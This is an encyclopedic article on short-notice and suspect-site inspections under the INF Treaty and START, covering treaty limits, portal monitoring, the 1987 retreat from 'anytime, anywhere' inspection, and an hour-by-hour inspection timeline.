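# Short-notice and suspect-site inspections under the INF Treaty and START

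## The two treaties and the kinds of inspection they allowed

From 1988 to 2009 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia and other successor states, inspected one another's missile bases, depots and factories under two arms control treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 put ceilings on the intercontinental weapons that both sides kept.

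Two kinds of inspection under these treaties came closest to a surprise visit. In a short-notice inspection, under the INF Treaty, the host learned which site the inspectors wanted to see only after they had landed in the country. In a suspect-site inspection, under START, inspectors visited one of a few plants named in the treaty to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile long-range missiles there. Surprise was limited in both cases because inspectors had to choose from a list. The INF Treaty's list consisted of declared sites, meaning bases, depots and plants that a party had reported, with coordinates, in the treaty's data exchange. The United States proposed a right to inspect anywhere, but the proposal was dropped during the negotiations.

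### What the treaties limited

The INF Treaty grew out of a dispute over the Soviet SS-20 missile, which began to replace the older SS-4s and SS-5s in the mid-1970s. The SS-20 had a range of 5,000 kilometers and carried three warheads, while the older missiles carried one. Its crews could also conceal it and move it quickly. According to the official narrative in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), NATO decided in 1979 to station 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe while offering talks. Soviet negotiators walked out of those talks in 1983 and came back in 1985. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987, and it entered into force on June 1, 1988.

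The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, along with their launchers. Each party had three years to destroy its stock and could never again produce, test or possess such weapons. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) reports that by May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692. The treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years and expired on May 31, 2001. The ban remained in force until August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

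START covered the larger weapons: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on July 31, 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It entered into force on December 5, 1994 and expired on December 5, 2009. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gave each side seven years to reduce its forces to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. No more than 1,100 of those warheads could be on mobile ICBMs.

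The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered, so once those missiles had been destroyed, a single SS-20 found anywhere in the Soviet Union would have been a violation. START set a ceiling instead, so inspectors who found a missile in a shed at a declared base could conclude nothing until they had compared it with the number the host had reported for that base.

### What satellites could and could not show

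Both treaties kept "national technical means" as the foundation of verification. This is the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, used to check compliance. The arms agreements of the 1970s had relied on these means almost entirely. The INF Treaty and START forbade each party to interfere with the other's sensors or to use concealment that impeded verification, except for ordinary shelters and cover at missile bases.

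Satellites worked well for monitoring anything that took months to build and then stayed in place. The negotiators relied heavily on this in START's counting rules. A new silo began to count once excavation and concrete pouring were complete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's missile tubes began to count when the shipyard launched the submarine. From then on, the treaty presumed that every silo and tube held a missile, so nobody had to look inside to count the missiles.

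This method did not work on anything under a roof. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains how American analysts estimated Soviet missile production before START. Their sensors covered the area around a plant only some of the time, and even then heavy traffic made it hard to tell vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles from those carrying something else. The resulting estimates were uncertain, and the error accumulated with each year of production.

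Canisters raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Soviet mobile missiles travelled in sealed launch canisters that looked much the same full or empty, so both treaties counted canisters as full by default. Under the INF Treaty, a launch canister of the banned type counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that it held no missile. Under START, a canister counted as full from the day it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile had been fired or removed for elimination.

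Mobile missiles made all of this worse because they had no silos to count. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-25, a single-warhead ICBM that moved by road, and the SS-24, which carried ten warheads and moved by rail. Some American analysts doubted that the United States could count them at all. Others worried that the Soviet Union might hide spare missiles and use them to reload launchers during a war or to expand its force suddenly. The Congressional Research Service adds that the United States did not know how many mobile missiles Soviet plants had built before START entered into force, so even a perfect count of later production would not have established the total.

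Both treaties provided for missile displays to make satellite monitoring easier. Under the INF Treaty, either side could request a display at one base for road-mobile ICBMs six times a year. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher garages and bring the missiles out, then leave them in the open until twelve hours after the request. This provision was to last three years at most, and START replaced it with a similar one that allowed seven requests a year. A display could show that a known base held the right kind and number of missiles, but not what was stored elsewhere.

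### The inspections

Before 1987, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much experience of hosting the other's inspectors. The United States had proposed on-site inspection for more than thirty years (Harahan 1993, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, opening chapter). The nearest precedent was the Stockholm Document of 1986, which allowed 35 states to send four-person teams to observe one another's large military exercises. The host state could not refuse. These states carried out five such inspections in 1987.

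The table shows what the two treaties added. Its START entries follow the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* and the U.S. government's commentary on it, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. A dagger marks short-notice and suspect-site inspections. Days run from each treaty's entry into force.

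| Treaty | Kind | Purpose | Notice | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Baseline | Check the first declared counts | Team names the site after landing | None; days 30 to 90 only |
| INF | Closeout | Confirm that missile activity at a site has ended | Team names the site after landing | None; within 60 days of the scheduled closure |
| INF | Short-notice † | Count the missiles and equipment at a declared site, or confirm that a closed site is still closed | Team names the site after landing; host has nine hours to bring it there | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five |
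| INF | Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Host announces date and place 30 days ahead (ten for destruction by launching) | None; attendance obligatory |
| INF | Portal monitoring | Check what leaves one missile plant | Permanent presence | One plant on each side |
| START | Baseline data; new facility | Check the first declared counts at a site | 16 hours before landing; team names the site 4 to 48 hours after | None |
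| START | Data update | Check later declared counts | 16 hours before landing; team names the site 4 to 24 hours after | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site |
| START | Suspect-site † | Confirm that no covert assembly of mobile ICBMs or their first stages is going on at a listed plant | As for data update | Within the same 15 |
| START | Reentry vehicle | Confirm that a missile carries no more warheads than the treaty attributes to it | As for data update | 10 a year |
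| START | Formerly declared facility | Confirm that a closed site still meets the rules | As for data update | 3 a year |
| START | Post-exercise dispersal | Account for mobile missiles after an exercise | 16 hours before landing; team names the base within 4 hours of landing at the latest | Up to 40 percent of the bases involved |
| START | Conversion or elimination; close-out; three kinds of exhibition | Confirm destruction, closure or technical data | 72 hours, with the site named in advance | None |
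| START | Portal monitoring | Count mobile ICBMs leaving the assembly plant | Permanent presence | Assembly plants for mobile ICBMs |

The meaning of "short-notice" varies between sources. INF inspectors used it only for the quota inspections in the third row. The American commentary on START applies it to seven kinds of inspection, including suspect-site inspections, and the Congressional Research Service counts 28 "short-notice" inspections a year under START by adding the quotas of 15, 10 and 3.

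The INF Treaty allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, according to Harahan's chapter *INF Short-Notice Inspections*. Neither side could use more than half of a year's quota in any one of the allied countries where the other kept missiles, a rule relevant to West Germany. Under START, suspect-site inspections drew on the same quota of 15 as inspections of operating missile bases, so each visit to a suspect site left one fewer for the bases. Neither side could inspect any one facility more than twice a year under that quota.

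Such visits were meant to discover little by themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors confirmed totals that came from satellites and from the data the parties exchanged. A state that wanted to cheat would find it risky to keep extra missiles at a declared base, where inspectors might appear the next day. It would have to build and supply a hidden base, which would cost more and give the satellites something to find.

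### Portal monitoring

The INF Treaty exempted production facilities from short-notice inspection, so inspectors could not use it to enter the plants that had made the banned missiles. Instead, the treaty provided for portal monitoring, in which each side permanently stationed inspectors at the gate and fence of one of the other's missile plants. The American team went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in the Udmurt republic west of the Urals, and the Soviet team went to Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah. Both began work on July 1, 1988, with up to 30 inspectors each. A fence surrounded each plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile limited by the treaty had to leave through a single gate, where the inspectors could measure it and look inside.

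The two plants were inspected for different reasons. Votkinsk had built the SS-20 and still built the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. One stage of the SS-25 looked like an SS-20 stage from outside, so a banned missile might have left the plant in a permitted missile's canister. Magna had made rocket motors for the Pershing II but no longer did. The treaty required a party that assembled no such look-alike missile to open a former production plant instead, so the Soviet Union could monitor the gate at Magna in return for allowing monitoring at Votkinsk.

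The two sides made the same bargain under START. To persuade the Soviet Union to accept monitors at its mobile-missile plants, the United States classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, though it was deployed in silos, and offered the Peacekeeper plant at Promontory, Utah, for monitoring. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START from January 1995 until December 2009. They also monitored the SS-24 plant at Pavlograd, in Ukraine, for five months in 1995. After that, only suspect-site inspections applied at Pavlograd, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* (2007), from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon body that took over American inspections in 1998. Russia's right to a monitoring post at Promontory ended in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had stopped.

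### The agencies, the commissions and the sites

When Reagan signed the INF Treaty, the United States had no organization to carry out inspections. He ordered the creation of one on January 15, 1988, and the On-Site Inspection Agency started work in February under Brigadier General Roland Lajoie with 40 people, many of them Russian linguists or former attachés in Moscow. The agency inspected sites abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors at home. Willford puts its staff at 241 by the end of 1990 and more than 840 by the end of 1996, though much of that growth came from other treaties, especially the one on conventional forces in Europe.

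The two governments exchanged messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which they had agreed to set up in September 1987. The centers passed on data updates, notices of missile movements and announcements that an inspection team was on its way. The Soviet center, part of the Defense Ministry, also organized the Soviet inspections and escorts.

Disputes that inspectors and escorts could not settle went to a standing commission, either the Special Verification Commission for the INF Treaty or the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for START. The INF commission met whenever either party asked, to resolve compliance questions and agree on better procedures. In December 1988, for example, it produced the working rules for Votkinsk. The commission had no outside arbiter, so a question stayed open until both governments accepted an answer.

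For the SS-20 base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, the INF data exchange gives the latitude and longitude to the second and lists nine missiles, nine launchers and nine launcher garages. For Greenham Common, in England, it lists 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers. Inspectors at either base could check these numbers by counting.

The Soviet list had 130 INF sites and the American list had 31. All nine American operating bases were in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Other American sites, including Magna, were in the United States. The Soviet sites stretched from East Germany and Czechoslovakia to Siberia. *INF Short-Notice Inspections* counts 72 bases and support facilities in the western Soviet Union alone, and Soviet escorts had to be able to reach each of them from Moscow within the nine hours. After 1991, the Soviet sites still open to inspection were in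 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

The equal quotas of twenty inspections a year therefore allowed Soviet teams to visit nearly two thirds of the American sites, but American teams to visit only about 15 percent of the Soviet ones.

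## How "anytime, anywhere" became a list of declared sites, 1986–1987

Inspectors on both sides could inspect only the sites on these lists. Between March and August 1987, American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect other sites, but they withdrew the request at about the time Soviet officials began to accept intrusive inspection.

### Soviet refusals and the Stockholm Document

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet side was the one that refused inspections. Baker, Hart and Doherty of Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation, a contractor, reviewed the record for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, apparently in late 1983. Their report, *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, begins with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control or inspect virtually all atomic energy work. Soviet representatives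 insisted that the United States give up its bombs before anyone negotiated controls, and they objected that the plan gave them no veto.

In the talks on a nuclear test ban, American and Soviet negotiators argued over how many inspections to allow each year. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so in 1961 the Americans wanted up to 20 visits a year to the sites of ambiguous tremors. By January 1963 they had come down to seven, but the Soviets never went above three. Soviet negotiators said that inspections would give foreign spies an opening and that demanding one amounted to accusing the host of cheating. The two sides also failed to agree on who would make up a team and what area it could search. Kennedy and Khrushchev eventually banned tests everywhere except underground and left each country to check the other with its own instruments.

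In 1964 Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, with inspections at declared factories and test sites and a separate quota of inspections for suspected violations elsewhere. The Soviet government rejected the proposal as too intrusive. The United States asked for a similar inspection arrangement in 1987.

American officials did not always mind when the Soviet Union refused inspections. In the arms talks of 1969 and 1970, the Nixon administration, under pressure in Congress to limit multiple-warhead missiles, offered to ban them if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. Soviet negotiators flatly rejected the offer. Baker and colleagues thought the condition had relieved the pressure at home with little risk that anyone would have to carry out the proposal.

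In talks on a complete test ban in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators accepted challenge inspections, which one party demands because it doubts the other's compliance. The host could still refuse an inspection if it supplied evidence that settled the question, and the talks ended without a treaty.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 removed the host's right to refuse visits, but only for large military exercises. From January 1, 1987, its signatories had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving more than 17,000 troops. According to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a state could carry out only one challenge inspection a year outside its own alliance, and the United States conducted one of the five inspections in the first year. The precedent was narrow because the officers went to watch exercises the host had scheduled, and no state had to open a factory to them.

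### The proposal of March 1987

When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he accepted on-site inspection of intermediate-range missiles in principle. Afterwards, Soviet negotiators were reluctant to discuss any details, even how inspectors would watch the destruction of missiles, according to *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, a then-secret account that the staff of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wrote for the Senate and Staples (1988) circulated. The deal under discussion at that time would have left each side 100 warheads outside Europe, which for the Soviet Union meant 33 SS-20s in Asia.

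The United States presented a draft treaty on March 4, 1987, and detailed verification provisions eight days later. Each side would declare where its missiles were and could keep them nowhere else. Inspectors would visit the declared facilities at short notice and monitor them continuously. They would also make short-notice inspections of "suspect sites," meaning any place in either country where the missiles or launchers could be. (START later gave the term a much narrower meaning.) This demand became known as "anytime, anywhere" inspection.

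American officials justified the demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections by pointing to the missiles that each side would keep. As long as some missiles were legal, neither side could ban production or flight tests, so seeing a new SS-20 outside a factory would not have proved a violation. Hidden missiles could also have used the legal force's spare parts and trained crews. At a meeting in Moscow in April, American officials told Soviet officials that verification would become simpler if the Soviet Union gave up the last 100 warheads too.

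The Soviet position changed over the next few months. By July Soviet negotiators had agreed in principle to exchange data and to let inspectors watch the eliminations and enter missile facilities, according to the narrative preceding the text in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987). On July 22 Gorbachev accepted the "double global zero," the removal of both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Time magazine reported that in August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed extremely strict inspection of chemical weapons installations and of missile sites and factories.

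### The American retreat

American negotiators in Geneva eased their demands in the last week of August. A few days later, Time described the March proposal as a system of challenge inspections at factories and missile sites on 24 hours' notice. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted it because they feared that the Soviet Union might agree. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association said that nobody had seriously considered what would happen if Soviet inspectors used the same right in the United States. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of them walking through a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall." Some hard-liners had supported the proposal because they hoped it would make the Soviet Union reject the treaty.

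The magazine quoted nobody from the FBI or the CIA and did not identify the allies. But the ACDA history that Staples circulated gives much the same reason. After Gorbachev accepted the double zero, American officials reexamined the proposal. Soviet inspectors would get the same rights as American ones, so the officials weighed the benefits of the inspections against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property. They concluded that something short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better.

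The worry seems to have been more about factories and other sensitive plants than about missile bases. In their earlier study, Baker and colleagues thought Soviet inspectors could learn little at the American Pershing bases in West Germany. Local people could already see most of what went on there, and public trails ran along the edge of the site where missiles stood on alert. With some warning, the units could halt sensitive work during a visit. The secrets inside the warheads and guidance systems would not be visible from outside. A right to inspect anywhere would have reached plants that had nothing to do with these missiles and had made no such preparations.

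In public the Reagan administration gave a different reason. The White House said that once every missile was gone, there would be no factories or operating launch sites left to inspect. American officials had made a similar argument in Moscow in April, so this was not purely an afterthought. But the argument was incomplete, because a total ban does not make it easier to detect a missile in a warehouse.

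Nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have accepted the March proposal. The Soviet spokesman, Gennadi Gerasimov, welcomed the American change and said diplomats in Geneva could now solve the remaining problems. The details of the March proposal would probably have been hard to agree on, because Soviet negotiators resisted short notice even at declared sites, arguing that the host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. At first they also wanted inspectors only to count the missiles the host showed them. The Americans, who presented a draft inspection protocol on September 14, wanted inspectors to be able to open any structure or container that could hide a missile, a stage or a launcher.

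The Soviet side eventually conceded both points. The United States had offered to let visiting teams travel in the host's aircraft if it got the rest of the procedures it wanted. Soviet negotiators delivered the data on their missile sites in four installments, the last on December 2, six days before the signing.

Soviet officers would be visiting American missile bases in five allied countries, so American officials consulted all five governments before showing the draft protocol to the Soviet side. On December 11, the United States and the five allies signed a separate agreement setting the terms on which inspectors could enter, so that no ally had to negotiate the inspections directly with the Soviet Union.

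### What Article XI allowed

Article XI of the treaty allowed short-notice inspections of the missile bases and support facilities that a party had listed, including those it had since closed. Support facilities included depots, repair shops, training centers and the factories that made launchers. Missile production plants, both current and former, were exempt. American inspectors could therefore enter a plant that had built SS-20 launchers but not the plant that had built the missile. A separate article forbade either party to keep banned missiles or their stages at a production plant once the treaty had been in force for 30 days, but inspectors could not enter the plant to check.

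The ACDA history gives no separate reason for this exemption, but the alarm about the Martin Marietta plant suggests one, since that company built the Pershing II.

The negotiators nearly dropped portal monitoring as well. Once the two sides were ready to ban all production, American officials decided that they no longer needed monitors outside the factories. Then in October Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 were similar, and proposed that Americans monitor Votkinsk. The similarity also led the Americans to insist on the open-roof displays at SS-25 bases.

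For the rest of Soviet territory the treaty relied on satellites, helped by rules that made any hidden missile illegal. A missile had to be at a listed place or in transit between two of them, and no journey could last more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of the journey's end, the owner had to report the times and places of departure and arrival, the means of transport, and at least one location for every four days of the journey. Neither party could open a new missile base or move an old one. If an American satellite had photographed an SS-20 in a forest, the United States could have raised the matter in the Special Verification Commission, but it had no right to inspect the site.

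### The argument over hidden missiles

Conservatives attacked the retreat as soon as it became public. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation told Time that the new arrangements could not guarantee against Soviet cheating. Senator Orrin Hatch, normally an ally of the White House, predicted an outcry for stronger measures. Some supporters of arms control were also disappointed, because they had hoped for a precedent for other treaties. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley replied that the treaty would have the most stringent verification of any arms control agreement in history. That could be true even after the retreat, because earlier agreements included so little inspection.

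Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks opened in 1981 and now advised Reagan on arms control, conceded Hackett's point in a speech to the National Press Club on December 15, 1987. He said the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no possibility of refusal would offer any hope of that, he said, and it was not in the American interest to give Soviet inspectors the same right. The speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

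Nitze defended the treaty by arguing that a secret stock of missiles would have no military significance unless the Soviet Union tested the missiles, trained troops to use them and maintained the bases they needed. It could not do any of this without the United States detecting it. Nitze judged the treaty by whether the United States would discover a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Hackett wanted a guarantee against any cheating, so the two men could disagree about the treaty even if they agreed about what inspectors would miss.

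American negotiators still took the danger of a secret stock seriously. They at first opposed a Soviet plan to destroy some missiles by launching them, because flight data could help keep hidden missiles reliable. The final treaty allowed up to 100 such launches, and the parties agreed to restrict the data the missiles could transmit.

American officials also disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The same CIA file contains a *New York City Tribune* article of February 4, 1988, about a quarrel in the Pentagon over the Soviet declaration of 650 SS-20s. According to unnamed sources, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Leonard Perroots, to lower his estimate. One faction argued that the treaty would let the Soviet Union keep a substantial covert force. This is thin evidence of what Carlucci did, but even if the article is wrong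 about him, inspectors could count 650 missiles at declared sites and still not know whether there were more elsewhere.

Thomas Halsted, ACDA's director of public affairs from 1977 to 1981, made a different criticism in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988), arguing that inspection was oversold. Reagan had spent years saying that earlier treaties were unverifiable, so his own had to include inspections to look better. Halsted thought inspections could do harm. If satellites raised a suspicion and inspectors found nothing at the site, officials in Washington might conclude that the inspectors' hosts had hidden the evidence. He recalled that Gerard Smith, who negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, had testified that he would rather have satellites than inspectors for this reason. In Halsted's view, the lack of a motive, rather than inspection, would prevent cheating, because the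 Soviet Union could openly build more SS-25s, which could hit any target that the SS-20 had covered.

Halsted's scenario is about inspections prompted by suspicion, but the INF Treaty let a party use its quota without suspecting anything. Baker and colleagues had recommended early and frequent inspections of this sort, because routine inspections carry no accusation and would make leaders less hesitant to inspect when they had a real doubt. Halsted's point about motive is stronger, and it supports Nitze's conclusion that a hidden SS-20 would be worth little. However, it depends on the SS-25 being a legal substitute for the SS-20, and would not hold for a treaty that left no such substitute.

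The Pacific-Sierra study dealt with an earlier American proposal to freeze the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles, but most of its reasoning applies to the later treaty. Baker and colleagues made modest claims for inspection, which they saw only as a supplement to satellites. Inspectors could look under roofs, settle questions that satellite pictures had left open, and help deter cheating at the sites they could visit.

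They did not expect inspectors to catch many violations in progress. A team's findings applied only to the time it spent at a site. If illegal missiles were there, the host would almost certainly delay the team until it had moved them, because discovery would be so politically damaging. A team might occasionally find a clerical error or something a subordinate had done without permission.

Baker and colleagues noted that an existing base would be the most useful place to keep extra missiles because the crews and equipment were already there. The United States would depend entirely on satellites and other remote sensors to monitor a secret site with no link to such a base. The ideal arrangement for verification alone would include a right to inspect any facility that could store a missile. Baker and colleagues doubted that American officials would ever give Soviet inspectors that much access,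 and the events of August 1987 confirmed their doubts.

They also looked for ways to make visits to declared sites more effective. One was for the team to withhold the site's name until it reached its point of entry, the airport where it had to arrive. A host with something to hide would then have several fewer hours to hide it. The negotiators of 1987 adopted the same method for short-notice inspections.

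## How an INF short-notice inspection worked, hour by hour

American and Soviet teams gave their hosts at least sixteen hours' notice before landing for a short-notice inspection. The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, which the U.S. State Department published with the main text, set a deadline for the team to name the site it had chosen and another for the host to take it there. Harahan, the official historian of the On-Site Inspection Agency, described how the two sides applied these rules.

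### Before the team took off

The two governments dealt with most border formalities in advance. Within a day of the treaty's entry into force, each gave the other a list of up to 200 citizens who might carry out visiting inspections, and separate lists of up to 200 portal monitors and up to 200 aircrew. The other side had 20 days to accept or reject each visiting inspector and 30 days to issue visas, which had to be valid for at least two years. It could later have an inspector removed from the list for breaking the rules or for having committed a crime on its territory. Everyone on the plane already had a visa, so the other side could not delay an inspection by holding up a visa application. The aircraft had a standing diplomatic clearance number to prevent similar delays.

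An inspection began with a message from one Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to the other, at least 16 hours before the inspectors' plane was due to arrive. The receiving center had an hour to acknowledge it. The message gave the point of entry, the estimated arrival time, the names of the inspectors and crew, and when the team leader would name the site. It did not identify the site or the type of inspection. The inspecting country then submitted a flight plan at least six hours before the plane left the last airfield outside the host country, and the host had to approve it at least three hours before that departure.

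American teams bound for Moscow usually assembled at the agency's office in Frankfurt, where they collected their equipment and final instructions. Teams bound for the eastern Soviet Union flew 10,880 kilometers to Tokyo, rested at Yokota Air Base and then flew another 3,000 kilometers to Ulan-Ude, in Siberia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet teams in Washington*, an online section of Harahan's history.

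Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marine Corps led the first American team into Moscow on July 1, 1988. The team was there for a baseline inspection, but the notice procedure was the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections* recounts that Soviet escorts and American embassy officials met the team at Sheremetyevo airport. The embassy had set up a special unit for this work because the protocol required an accredited diplomat to meet each arriving aircrew.

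### From landing to designation

The treaty named eleven airports as points of entry. Two were in the United States, at Washington and San Francisco (in practice, Travis Air Force Base), and two were in the Soviet Union, at Moscow and Ulan-Ude. The other seven were in allied countries that had missile sites.

Within the United States and the Soviet Union, a team had to use the point of entry closest to the site it wanted to inspect. How much the first message revealed about the site therefore depended on the airport it named. In July 1988 Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Wagovich of the On-Site Inspection Agency told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that Soviet inspectors landing at Travis could go to perhaps five sites, in California, Arizona, Utah and Colorado. The treaty listed only one missile base in the Netherlands, at Woensdrecht, so a message naming Schiphol all but identified the site. An American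 team landing in Moscow could choose among 72 sites. Under the same rules, American inspectors could surprise their hosts more than Soviet inspectors could, because the Soviet Union had many more sites.

Once the plane had landed, the escorts took charge of the inspectors, arranging their meals and lodging and deciding where they could go until the inspection began. The escorts also examined the equipment with the inspectors present. They could impound anything that served no purpose under the treaty and keep it until the inspectors left the country.

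The team leader then had to tell the escorts the site's name and coordinates and the type of inspection. For a short-notice inspection, the protocol required this designation between four and 24 hours after the estimated arrival.

Press accounts from 1988 give other figures. The Los Angeles Times article about Travis gave inspectors 48 hours to name their sites, which was correct only for the baseline inspections then under way. The newspaper's *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* says the treaty gives American officials 24 hours' notice and the General Dynamics plant in San Diego only four. The protocol gives neither figure as a notice period. The reporter may have confused the 24-hour and four-hour limits on designation with notice periods, or San Diego may have been close enough to the point of entry for the journey to take less than the permitted time. A Soviet description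 reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists correctly states that the inspector must announce the site within 24 hours of arriving.

### The nine hours

Suppose an American plane is due in Moscow at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the team leader has said he will name the site at noon, the earliest time the protocol allows. If each side uses all the time it has, the inspection runs as follows.

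| Step | Limit in the protocol | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Host receives notice | At least 16 hours before the estimated arrival | Monday, 16:00 |
| Team lands | At the notified time | Tuesday, 08:00 |
| Team leader names the site | 4 to 24 hours after the estimated arrival | Tuesday, 12:00 |
| Host stops treaty items from leaving the site | Within 1 hour of the time set for naming it | Tuesday, 13:00 |
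| Team reaches the site | Within 9 hours of the time set for naming it | Tuesday, 21:00 |
| Briefing ends and inspection starts | Within 1 hour of reaching the site | Tuesday, 22:00 |
| Inspection ends | After no more than 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agrees | Wednesday, 22:00, or Thursday, 06:00 |
| Team and escort complete the report | Within 4 hours of the end of the inspection | Thursday, 02:00, or Thursday, 10:00 |

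In this example, the Soviet Union has 29 hours' warning from the first message to the team's arrival at the gate (16 + 4 + 9), but the site itself has at most nine. If the team leader had waited the full 24 hours before naming the site, the country would have had 49 hours' warning, and the site's maximum would still have been nine.

The nine hours ran from the time announced in the first message. The protocol let the team leader name the site earlier, but this gave the host more time to prepare because its deadline stayed the same.

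The host needed most of this time for travel. According to *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, the most distant of the 72 western sites was Bayram Ali, in Turkmenistan, and neither country could have met the deadline without dedicated aircraft.

The movement restrictions were meant to stop the host from emptying the site while the inspectors were on their way. Within an hour of the time set for designation, the host had to stop missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment covered by the treaty from leaving, and the ban lasted until the inspectors arrived. The host still had up to an hour to move equipment before the ban took effect, and for the next eight hours only its own guards enforced it.

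A commander with an undeclared missile could have used those hours to drive it out of the gate. But the launcher or transporter would then have been on an open road, where a satellite might photograph it, and he would have had to find another place to put it. To use the earlier 20 hours safely, the host would have had to clear every suspicious item from every site the team might choose, which meant 72 places around Moscow. The short notice forced a cheating host to hide things either all the time or in a hurry, though it did not make hiding a missile impossible.

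If the host delivered the team late, the inspecting party could continue the inspection or cancel it, and a cancelled inspection did not count against its quota. The protocol set no fine or automatic penalty. Either government could raise repeated delays with the Special Verification Commission.

### What the host had to keep ready

Because of the nine-hour deadline, the host had to have transport available before it knew the destination. American planners found that commercial airline schedules would not work. They considered leasing aircraft, using military ones or combining the two, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*. In the spring of 1988 the Air Force agreed to carry inspection and escort teams as a priority. Another section posted by the Federation says that the Air Force's Military Airlift Command had to be able to send a plane to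 Dulles or Travis at short notice and fly the team to whichever site the inspectors named, with backup aircraft in case the first one broke down. The command also helped move Soviet teams around Western Europe, where the United States had 12 sites open to short-notice inspection.

The host also needed escorts who could receive the inspectors without obstructing them or showing them too much. The On-Site Inspection Agency formed escort teams at its offices in Washington, San Francisco and Frankfurt. Each team had a chief, a deputy, linguists and missile specialists. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the teams practised on mock inspections in April and May 1988.

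In June the agency flew American and Soviet reporters from Dulles to the Redstone Arsenal in Alabama for a rehearsal. When a Soviet reporter asked where the nuclear warheads were, Colonel Thomas Brown, who managed the Pershing program, replied that the treaty did not limit warheads, so the visitors were not entitled to see them and he was not obliged to discuss them. The rehearsal went smoothly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*, but it had taken more than a week to prepare, and a real inspection would give the base nine hours.

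In the first weeks, five Soviet teams totaling 50 inspectors overloaded the American reception at Travis when they arrived on one plane with 30 support staff, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* reported. This could happen because the protocol allowed ten baseline inspections at a time. It allowed each party only two short-notice inspections at once, one at an active site and one at a closed site. On a Tuesday in April 1989, two Soviet teams landed in Washington and chose a missile storage depot at Redstone and a former launch test center near Cape Canaveral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Both sites had to be ready for visitors, although each team saw only one.

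### A day on the site

A short-notice team had at most ten inspectors, including its leader and deputy, and at least two had to speak the host's language. American teams included linguists and specialists in missile operations. Soviet inspectors were mostly senior officers from the missile forces. At the site, the team could split into groups of at least two inspectors.

The inspection opened with a briefing of no more than an hour on safety and what was at the site. At an active site, the escort gave the team leader the number of treaty-limited items present and a diagram showing where each was, which the inspectors then had to verify. They could patrol the perimeter, post people at the exits and look inside any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile, a stage, a launcher or support equipment. Before searching a building, they could station people at its larger doors so that nobody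 could move a missile out as they entered.

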